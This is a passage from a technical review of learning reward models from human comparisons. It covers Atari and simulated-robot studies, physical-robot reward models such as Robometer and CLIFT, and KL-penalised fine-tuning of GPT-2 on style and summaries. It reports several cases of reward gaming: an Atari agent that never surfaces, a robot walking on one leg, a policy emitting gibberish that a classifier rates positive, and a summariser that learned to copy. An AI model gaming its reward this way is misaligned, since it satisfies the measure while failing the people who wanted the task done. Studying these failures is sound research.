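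The researchers call the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning that they outscored the expert who recorded the demonstrations. That expert lost at Pong by eight points on average. The agents' Breakout scores in the table also beat the expert's, although the researchers don't count that game. In most of the other games the agents scored far below the expert, but so did most of the agents trained on the true reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents trained on the true reward scored only 4,640 and the expert scored 33,220, so using a learned reward explains little of the agents' gap to the expert.

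Seaquest was different, because training on the true reward produced about 25 times the score that training on the learned reward did. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent trained on the learned reward never learned to surface. The researchers had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, which an agent that stayed underwater could make up for by shooting more enemies. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the player earns for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

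Demonstrations also took little human time. At the game's normal speed, the five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes in total, whereas 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Even a fifth of them, usually a single game, made a significant difference. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert was easy to beat.

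### Learning from fewer answers

Recording a demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made two changes to the 2017 method to try to learn from fewer human judgements without using demonstrations.

Before anyone answers a question, the agent explores by itself. For each state s it visits, it gets a reward of log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖, where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state to s among those it has visited so far. The reward is high for states unlike the earlier ones, so the agent learns to move in many different ways. The first clips then show varied behaviour instead of twitching, so people can give more useful answers.

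The other change lets the agent reuse old experience. The policy gradient methods used in 2017 learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. Algorithms that store and replay experience need much less of it, but the stored rewards come from outdated versions of the reward model. PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic answers matched its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. A re-implementation of the 2017 method performed worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks. In a test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and the initial exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method in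 two of the three walking and running tasks.

The researchers answered the questions themselves for some new behaviours. The hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and the four-legged robot learned to wave a leg from 200. The backflip comparison is loose because nobody measured the quality of the two backflips, but it suggests that the 2017 method needed many of its answers because of the policy's learning algorithm and uninformative early clips.

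PEBBLE also exposed a flaw in the hand-written reward of a walking benchmark. An agent trained on that reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. The researchers used 200 human judgements to teach it to walk on both.

### Simulated people who make mistakes

PEBBLE's benchmark results still came from a perfect oracle. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six simulated teachers to test the effect of less reliable answers.

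| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every later step in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps carry more than half of the total weight, and the first step carries almost none.

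Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, which give wrong answers. In the harder walking task, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner however small the difference, so the reward model was probably fitting differences that didn't matter.

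This looks worse than the Atari results. Ibarz and colleagues also simulated wrong answers and found that error rates of 5% to 10%, the range they had observed in people, had little effect in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where they seriously hurt performance. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, and the Atari agents also learned from demonstrations. The harm a 10% error rate does can therefore vary widely, depending on what else the agent can learn from.

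B-Pref tried to protect the reward model from wrong answers by softening them, so that a preference for A counts as 95% for A and 5% for B. This barely helped in its test on the walker. B-Pref presents the technique as following Christiano and colleagues, but their 2017 method adjusts the predicted probability instead, which limits the loss from any one wrong answer to about 3. With softened answers, that loss still grows without limit as the predicted reward totals for A and B move apart. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well the original safeguard works.

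The benchmark varies one kind of error at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher matches a real person. The teachers' mistakes are also random, whereas the human habits and blind spots described earlier push many answers in the same direction. Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to a set-up in which people give a yes-or-no judgement of a single clip.

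### How well synthetic answers predict human ones

More recent studies have compared human and synthetic answers directly. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies from recorded behaviour, using the same seven datasets with both kinds of answer. The average score was 78.6 with synthetic answers and 75.5 with human ones. In the four tasks with a robot arm, the scores differed by less than two points. The largest difference was in one of the two walker datasets, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. (Two of the arm tasks have identical synthetic results, so one of them may be a copying error.)

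*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap when eight people rated complete runs, although they often gave different ratings to runs with almost the same true reward. A policy can apparently perform well even if many individual answers differ from the oracle's, perhaps because the reward model mainly needs to tell good behaviour from bad.

Some of these departures reflect what people want. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. For one kind of pair, most preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route. The screen showed each clip's true reward to help with close calls, so without those numbers the volunteers might have chosen the lower-reward clip more often.

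Careful preparation can make people's answers much more consistent. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), researchers recruited annotators with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, gave them five worked examples, checked their answers along the way and revised the task descriptions. The annotators eventually agreed with the researchers 98% of the time. That is far higher than the agreement rates for judging summaries, but the process required experts who already knew the right answers.

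A synthetic oracle can reasonably stand in for people when they have clear instructions and the true reward captures what they care about. It is a poor substitute when they also care about style, or when they disagree about the goal, as the crowd workers in Zhou and Biyik's study apparently did.

### What the simulator supplied

Most of the evidence in this section depends on synthetic answers from an oracle. In the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, the three main set-ups with synthetic answers covered nine games and four schedules, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 324 runs and over a million answers. At 750 answers an hour, people would have needed about 1,400 hours to give them. With human answers, the researchers tested only one set-up with two schedules, with a single run for each.

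The simulator also supplied the experience. Each of the 324 runs needed 50 million steps of an Atari game, which is about 39 days of nonstop play at normal speed. PEBBLE needs less experience, but some of its savings disappear on harder tasks. The robot-arm tasks in B-Pref allowed 10,000 or 20,000 answers, which would take a person roughly 13 or 27 hours at the same rate.

Knowing the true reward also helped researchers tune their methods before the final evaluation. The B-Pref team adjusted all its algorithms' settings separately for each environment, and Ibarz and colleagues found the right scale for their learned reward by experiment. In a simulator, a researcher can try a setting, measure the true reward and try another. Someone teaching a robot to clean a table would have to retrain it for each new setting and judge every attempt by eye.

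Finally, failure in a simulator uses up only computing time. The hopper could fall over any number of times while learning its backflip, and the program restarted it each time.

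## Moving to physical robots

With a physical robot, a person has to put the objects back after every attempt, and a bad attempt can break the robot or whatever it is holding. Both problems limit how many attempts a policy can learn from. They also affect the reward model, because they determine which behaviour people get to judge and how anyone can check whether the learned reward is right.

### What is lost outside the simulator

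Training on a physical robot is slow. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) trained each policy for 300,000 steps in a simulated kitchen, but gave each policy on a real Franka arm only 100 attempts, or about 15,000 steps. At roughly ten actions a second, those steps amount to 25 minutes of movement, yet the 100 attempts took 60 to 90 minutes. The rest of the time presumably went to resetting the scene, scoring the recordings and updating the networks. With so little practice, a policy may never recover from a misleading reward, whereas in simulation, more data made up for some of the reward's flaws.

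Resetting the scene by hand also makes attempts harder to compare. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), who trained a humanoid robot in *CLIFT*, point out that real attempts never start from identical states. Small changes in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can change how hard the task is, so the better of two recorded attempts may have had an easier start. Training also requires a way to determine when an attempt is over. If the reward model is used for this and wrongly detects success, it ends the attempt early and rewards the wrong behaviour.

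The simulated robots of 2017 began by moving at random, which could damage a real arm or its surroundings. Verghese and Atkeson therefore trained a starting policy on ten demonstrations, froze it, and let reinforcement learning add only limited corrections to its actions. Precautions like this make very bad behaviour rare, which also leaves the reward model with few examples of it. (ReQueST avoided this problem by showing people imagined clips, but only in simulated worlds.)

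In the simulated kitchen, a hand-written reward could use the exact angle of the microwave door. On the real arm, the reward model had to infer movement from camera images alone. Cameras also don't show contact forces or how firmly a gripper is holding an object.

On a physical robot, there is no true reward to check the result against and no synthetic oracle to answer questions. Researchers count successes instead, sometimes over as few as 20 attempts. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 attempts is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and over 100 attempts by about 5. Counting successes also doesn't show whether the robot handled the object roughly.

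### Making a few judgements go further

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel and colleagues (2014) taught a real robot to grasp objects. They had no reliable automatic measure of success, so a person rated some of the robot's attempts, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicted ratings for the rest. The program used this uncertainty to choose which attempts to have the person rate. The learned reward also worked on a similar task. The model's input was a compact description of each attempt's outcome, which is much easier to learn from than images, but someone has to design it.

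Cabi and colleagues (2019) used camera images and far more data in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. They stored more than 400 hours of recordings of robot arms doing various tasks. In reward sketching, a person watches a video and draws a curve that rises as the robot gets closer to its goal. One curve labels every frame, so a person can produce hundreds of labels a minute. Rahtz and colleagues later collected the same kind of curve for their imagined clips. Cabi and colleagues trained the reward model mainly on the order of the frames. If the curve was clearly higher at one frame than at another in the same video, the model had to give the first frame a reward that was larger by a set margin.

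The fitted model then assigned a reward to every stored frame, including those recorded for other tasks, so the researchers could reuse old recordings to train a policy for a new task without moving the robot. Training on a fixed store of recordings, called offline reinforcement learning, needs no resets and carries no risk of damage until researchers test the policy. Cabi and colleagues trained policies to lift and stack blocks and to handle cloth. To teach a robot to insert a USB key, they alternated between collecting data, sketching and training, and within eight hours the robot succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts.

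*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reduced the number of answers people had to give by first training the reward model on related tasks. These tasks were simulated and had known rewards, so a program could answer the questions. The goal was to find starting weights that could be adapted to a new task with only a few answers. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method reduced the feedback needed for a new task by a factor of 20. Hejna and Sadigh also demonstrated it on a real Franka Panda arm.

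In all three systems, a person still had to judge the robot's behaviour on each new task. Several reward models published in 2026 are designed to remove that step.

### One mark for a whole attempt

RoboReward (January 2026) is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input. Given a video of a robot and a written instruction, it scores the robot's progress on the task from 1 to 5. Its developers fine-tuned an openly available model, Qwen3-VL, on about 45,000 trajectories. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the developers had commercial models write instructions that the recorded behaviour does not satisfy. A successful video paired with one of these instructions can serve as an example of failure.

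In February 2026, Verghese and Atkeson tested the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward on a simulated task, opening a microwave. Policies trained on its marks did better than policies that received a 1 for success and a 0 otherwise, but worse than policies trained on any of three dense rewards, which give feedback at every step. One mark for a whole attempt doesn't show which actions led to it. The comparison covers only this task, and one of the dense rewards was the researchers' own. They think the two kinds of reward could work together, with a dense reward guiding each step and RoboReward judging success at the end.

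Their own reward comes from videos of people doing household tasks. From these videos, a network learns to predict how points on the relevant object, such as the microwave door, move from one frame to the next. When the robot attempts the task, the reward at each step measures how closely the points move in the predicted direction. The researchers call this modelling human preferences, but no one makes any comparisons, so the method is closer to inverse reinforcement learning.

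The real-arm experiments compared this reward with VIP, an earlier model that estimates how much time separates an image from a picture of the goal, but did not include RoboReward. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs with 20 test attempts each.

| Task | Starting policy | Trained on predicted motion | Trained on VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
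| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

Training on VIP made the policies worse on every task. In one run on the cloth task, the robot skipped the corner it should have picked up and moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner, where the gripper was in the goal picture. In one attempt at the microwave task, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, but the motion-based reward was zero because the door hadn't moved.

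The motion-based reward also had a flaw at first. Its values ran from 0 to 1, and completing the task ended the attempt, so the robot learned to keep moving the objects for more reward instead of finishing. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted 1 from the reward at every step. As in the maze example from the section on fitting a reward model, a constant added to the reward at every step determined whether finishing was worthwhile.

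### How Robometer learns from pairs

In March 2026, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, presented a single model that produces a reward at every step and accepts any written instruction. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. (The count includes separately labelled segments. One set of 34,098 long recordings contributes 216,911 trajectories.)

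Robometer predicts how far the task has progressed at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos follows the instruction better. The researchers add up the losses for these three predictions:

loss = L(progress) + L(success) + L(preference)

For an expert demonstration of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T, so the model should predict 0.5 halfway through. The success target is 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. Recordings often continue for a moment after the robot has finished, so the researchers looked at ten recordings from each data source and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source.

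A target based on time makes no sense for a failed attempt, in which the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. The preference loss lets the model learn from these recordings too. The network takes eight frames from each of two videos and outputs the probability that the first video is better. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but the probability doesn't come from the Bradley–Terry formula.

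Under that formula, every answer directly constrains the reward. Robometer instead calculates the preference in a separate output layer that has access to both videos at once. The policy trains on the progress output, which the comparisons affect only through the layers the two outputs share. Liang and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry version, which scores each video separately, but it was much worse at ranking attempts.

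No person labels the pairs. A program makes them from existing recordings in three ways:

- **Success against failure.** The program takes two attempts at the same task and marks the expert demonstration as better than the failed attempt. If both attempts have a score for partial progress, the higher score wins.
- **Wrong instruction.** The program takes recordings of two different tasks and keeps one of the instructions. The recording that matches it wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0.
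- **Rewound video.** The program plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that a robot that has just put a cup down appears to pick it up again. The forward version wins, and the progress targets fall during the rewound part.

### Whose judgement the reward reflects

People contributed to these labels indirectly, by performing the demonstrations, describing the tasks and, in some datasets, grading the attempts. In one dataset, a vision-language model had labelled which attempts succeeded. These labels were so noisy that the researchers filtered them with another model and discarded 45% of the trajectories. Robometer also trained on RoboReward's data, including the machine-written instructions.

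The resulting reward therefore reflects only human judgements of how far the robot got with its assigned task. Two attempts at the same task with full marks never form a pair, so the model gets no evidence about which one people would prefer, for example because the robot handled the object more gently. The progress target also assumes that the demonstrator advanced at a steady pace. Verghese and Atkeson criticise time-based targets in general for this reason, because when a person hesitates or stops to do something else, every earlier frame looks further from the goal.

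### How well Robometer ranks attempts

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new trajectories from three universities, including some from robots that were not in the training data, though a table in their appendix lists only 571 trajectories. They measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text), which would mean 82% right and 18% wrong if there were no ties. The smaller version of RoboReward scored 0.50 and the larger one 0.47.

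Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data alone, so its advantage came partly from the training method and partly from the extra data. The table shows the effect of the comparisons. The first column of results shows how closely predicted progress followed the passage of time in successful videos, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column shows the average difference in final reward between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

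| Training | Progress within successful videos | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

A model trained only on progress learns what a task normally looks like over time, but it gives failures almost as much reward as successes. About 70% of the improvement in ranking came from pairs made by rewinding videos or swapping instructions, which requires no failed recordings. Recorded failures added less, perhaps because there were fewer of them. Datasets that mix successes and failures make up only 13% of the training trajectories, and nearly three quarters of those trajectories come from simulators.

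### Results on real robots

Liang and colleagues then trained real robots with Robometer's reward, without adapting it to the tasks, and compared it mainly with the smaller version of RoboReward. They started with a Franka arm controlled by π₀, a pretrained policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The reward model also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

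On a single-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and ended at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks for the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Giving full marks ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

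In offline training on two tasks with an SO-101 arm, using a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations, policies trained on Robometer's reward had 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. In another experiment, policies for a two-armed Trossen robot learned to imitate 100 task-relevant segments that Robometer had found in unlabelled recordings. On stirring a pot and opening a drawer, this gave an average of 4.5 times the success rate of the best competing search method.

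The paper summarises these results as 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best baseline. These multiples are less precise than they look, because each policy had only 20 test attempts. On the single-stage task, 85% against 55% means 17 successes against 11. The multiple of 2.5 for the two Franka tasks is the average of the multiples for each task, 1.5 and 3.5. Dividing Robometer's total successes on both tasks by the baseline's gives 2.1. Even so, Robometer did better than RoboReward in every kind of training the researchers tried, across three robots.

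They also tested whether Robometer could detect failures, using 100 recordings of a Franka arm doing seven tasks. Seventy of the recordings were failures, half of them irreversible, such as drops and spills, and half of them attempts that stalled or ended too early. The method looks for inconsistencies in the predicted progress, such as a sudden fall, a plateau or an oscillation. Robometer averaged 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74, while a method based on the policy's uncertainty scored 0.48. Robometer's lowest score was 0.58, on folding a towel.

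The paper calls this score F1, but it can't be the usual F1 for detecting failures. VLAC, another reward model, frequently flagged recordings as failures but scored 0 on five of the seven tasks, whereas flagging all 100 recordings would normally score 0.82. Readers can use the scores to compare the methods, but the scores don't show what share of failures each method caught.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss problems that a camera doesn't show, such as a weak grip, until they have visible effects. It may also lose track of important events in very long tasks, because it uses only a few frames. They did not train it to recognise safety-critical situations.

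### When machine labels contradict each other

Machine-made labels can be as inconsistent as human ones. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, August 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In 20% of cases, the video with the lower score won the comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human experts' rankings than the scores did, which fits the earlier experience with human annotators.

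The researchers therefore keep the comparisons and adjust the scores to match them, making the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

The correction removes all contradictions from the training data by construction, but it can still carry GPT-5-mini's mistakes into the scores. The method also needs comparisons that form a consistent ranking. In fewer than 1% of the groups of videos they didn't, and human experts relabelled these exceptions.

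To train the reward model to recognise objects and actions, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge answers to questions about what the videos show. On a benchmark that covers all these kinds of judgement, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.0%, almost the same as GPT-5-mini's 78.1%. The RoboReward model of the same size scored about 68%, but its developers had trained it only to score progress, so the broader benchmark favours the newer model. The newer model's scores agreed with its own comparisons 72% of the time, versus 57% for RoboReward and 68% for GPT-5-mini.

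### A hundred human comparisons

CLIFT, published in July 2026, uses human comparisons to choose between machine-generated rewards. Chen and colleagues worked with a Unitree G1 humanoid and Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google model that users can fine-tune by submitting examples, without access to its weights. Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The team built the reward model in four steps.

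1. One expert compared 100 pairs of recordings, shown side by side from three camera angles. The expert chose the attempt that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts.
2. GPT-5.5 scored the frames of each recording from 0 to 100, using a written scale of milestones and a list of failures that force a score of 0. The frames were in random order, so their position gave no hint of progress. The researchers collected 12 different sequences of scores for each recording.
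3. A program picked one sequence per recording so that the total scores agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible.
4. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to predict the selected scores, and used it to score all later attempts.

The expert's answers can correct GPT-5.5 when it tends to overrate certain attempts, such as one that got further but involved a clumsy grasp. But they only loosely constrain the scores. The 100 pairs contain about 200 recordings, so most recordings appear in only one pair. Each pair has 12 × 12 = 144 possible combinations of scores, and the expert's answer rules out only those that put the recordings in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 and the written scale therefore determine most of the reward. No reported experiment leaves out the human comparisons, so it is unclear how much they helped.

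Google's fine-tuning service accepts examples of behaviour but not rewards, so the researchers turned the rewards into labels. They cut each attempt into short chunks of movement. For each chunk, they added up the reward over the following 1.8 seconds and compared the total with those for chunks from other attempts that started in similar-looking situations. Chunks in the top 30% got a positive label and the rest got a negative one. The researchers trained the model on both kinds, with the label as part of its input, and always set the label to positive during deployment. A failed attempt can therefore still provide examples of good movements.

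For each task, the researchers recorded two hours of demonstrations and ran two rounds of training, with 100 robot attempts in each. They also applied the method to π₀.₅, an openly available model from Physical Intelligence. The table shows success rates over 100 attempts.

| Task | Gemini, demonstrations only | Gemini, after two rounds | π₀.₅, demonstrations only | π₀.₅, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
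| Pack an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Insert a bottle in a cup carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Pass a plate from hand to hand | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 46% for π₀.₅ on both of the harder tasks. When the researchers imitated only the best 30% of whole attempts, Gemini reached about 84% on the plate task. They attribute the difference to this simpler version discarding the useful movements in failed attempts.

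The final success rates are for starting layouts the robot had already trained on. Each task had between five and ten fixed layouts, and the attempts that measured success in one round became training data for the next. The paper reports no results for new layouts. The robot also learned behaviour that was not in the demonstrations, such as turning the box before grasping it and retrying a failed insertion. The expert had compared only demonstrations and attempts by the starting policy, so the reward model scored this new behaviour without any human comparisons of it.

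## Moving to natural language

Working with text avoids most of the physical obstacles of working with robots. A language model can write another summary in seconds, nothing breaks, and nobody has to reset a scene. But researchers usually have no true reward to check against, because no program can calculate how good a summary is.

Ziegler and colleagues ran the first large test of the 2017 loop on a pretrained language model. They argue that reward learning has to work in language before it can be practical and safe for real tasks. People who want to give an AI system a complicated goal, particularly one that involves values, will usually have to put it into words. The system may also have to explain itself to the people who judge it. Some proposals for supervising more capable systems depend on this, such as debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a human judge.

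They also saw problems with the existing ways of training language models. A model that only imitates human text gets no practice at correcting its own mistakes. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning with formulas such as ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. But raising the ROUGE score can make the summaries worse. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), adds that human judgements can bring criteria such as "don't lie" into training.

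### A language model as a policy

GPT-2 is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). This already makes it a policy, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. The team used a version with 774 million parameters. It received a passage x and wrote an output y, and the reward model scored the finished output. The team trained GPT-2 on 2 million such outputs per run using PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

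There were four tasks. In each one, labelers picked the best of four outputs.

| Task | Passage | Output | Labelers chose | Answers in the main runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32 to 64 tokens from a book | 24 tokens | The most positive and happy continuation | 5,000 |
| Descriptiveness | 32 to 64 tokens from a book | 24 tokens | The most vividly descriptive continuation | 5,000 |
| TL;DR | A Reddit post, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary | 60,000 |
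| CNN/Daily Mail | A news article, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary | 60,000 |

(TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users write above their own short summary of a post.)

### The KL penalty

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues used the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where ρ is the starting language model, π is the policy in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy makes an output ten times as likely as the starting model did, that output costs β log 10, or about 2.3β. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed. The team took the idea from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in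 2017 to generate music.

The penalty has three purposes:

- It keeps the outputs varied. Without it, the best policy would be to write the highest-scoring output every time.
- It keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model was fitted to, where its scores are most likely to be right.
- In the two style tasks, it supplies part of the goal. Labelers judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

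The first purpose would remain even with a perfect reward model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that maximising reward alone always moves probability away from every output except the best, so a model that could write many good stories ends up writing one. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as separate from errors in the reward.

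Ziegler and colleagues also showed what happens without the penalty, which keeps the policy's output close to real language. They trained a policy to write text that a classifier of positive and negative reviews would rate as positive. In the samples they printed, it responded to every passage with the same string of words, including "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. The team then replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, and the text varied more but was still gibberish.

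With the penalty, a formula gives the best possible policy:

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

| | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Output B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.23 | above 0.999 |

At β = 1, B's weight is 0.1 × e = 0.272 and A's is still 0.9, so B's share is 0.272 / 1.172 = 0.23. At β = 0.1, B's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,203, and A's share is almost zero.

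The difference comes from the size of the penalty. A policy that always writes B earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of β log 10. At β = 1, its net reward is 1 − 2.30 = −1.30, which is worse than the 0.10 it would get by not changing. The compromise in the table gets 0.16. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always writing B is only 0.23, so the net reward is 0.77, well above the 0.10 for not changing.

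Korbak and colleagues note that the formula has the form of a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and β determines how strongly the evidence counts. An output that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. The formula describes the ideal result of training, but real training can fall short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy for the review classifier and found that the policy they had trained was still significantly worse after 2 million outputs, although more training closed most of the gap.

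For summaries, they used small values of β, 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, after scaling the reward so that its standard deviation over the starting model's outputs was 1. At β = 0.03, an improvement of one standard deviation justifies making a summary e³³ times as likely, a factor in the hundreds of trillions. But a summary can have 75 tokens, and making each of them about 1.6 times as likely is enough to produce that factor.

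Runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore set a target distance and had a program adjust β to reach it. If the policy was further away than the target, the program raised β by up to 2% at a time. The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

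Training on human feedback still typically includes a KL penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this penalizes the policy for writing things that were unlikely under the starting model, but not for dropping things the starting model would have written. In the example, a policy that always writes A incurs a penalty of only β log(1/0.9), or about 0.1β, even though it never writes B. Programs also estimate the divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some common ways of using these estimates bias the updates, which can make training unstable or even cause it to collapse.

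### Style from 5,000 answers

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the loop with the review classifier in place of human judges. With 20,000 to 60,000 of its answers, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's output.

Real labelers needed to give far fewer answers. After 5,000 answers, they preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for both style tasks, but its results table and OpenAI's announcement give 88% for sentiment.) They also preferred the sentiment model to the one trained on the review classifier in 77% of comparisons. A classifier of product reviews is a plausible substitute for human judgement of cheerful fiction, so this is decent evidence that collecting human judgements was worthwhile.

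Training on more answers made little difference. The models trained on 5,000 answers won 48% and 47% of comparisons with models trained on 20,000. Policies trained offline, with all answers collected beforehand on the original model's text, did about as well as policies trained online. The team suggests that style tasks need very little data, since earlier work had shown that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of labels.

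The samples suggest that the sentiment model did this by mentioning smiles. In the appendix, seven of the nine continuations from the trained model mention one, and none of the nine from the original model do. Smiling characters are a legitimate way to make a continuation positive and happy, but the policy seems to have learned a narrow range of ways to do so, even with the KL penalty.

### Summaries that beat the human ones

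For the summaries, the team collected answers online as the policy changed. The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 answers. Each figure covers 1,024 posts or articles. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
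| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The same method with offline data | 64% | 65% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

(The introduction says that online data won 71% of the time on TL;DR. The table's 64% is the figure used here.)

Online data seem to have helped with summaries, though they did not help with style. The evidence is noisier than one would expect from a sample of 1,024, because training runs vary and the team could not afford to repeat them with human answers. On TL;DR, for example, the model trained on 60,000 answers beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

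The model beat the human summaries almost every time on TL;DR, yet lost to a program that copies only the first three sentences. Both results together are hard to explain if the model had learned to summarise well.

This happened because the model had itself learned to copy. The next table shows the percentage of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source, and how many of 30 summaries contain only statements the source supports. The researchers judged the accuracy themselves.

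| Summaries from | Copied, TL;DR | Copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human answers | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human answers only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

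Nothing in the network's design encourages copying. The policy also copied selectively. On news articles, its summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reward model had learned anything more than to reward copying.

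### Two explanations for the copying

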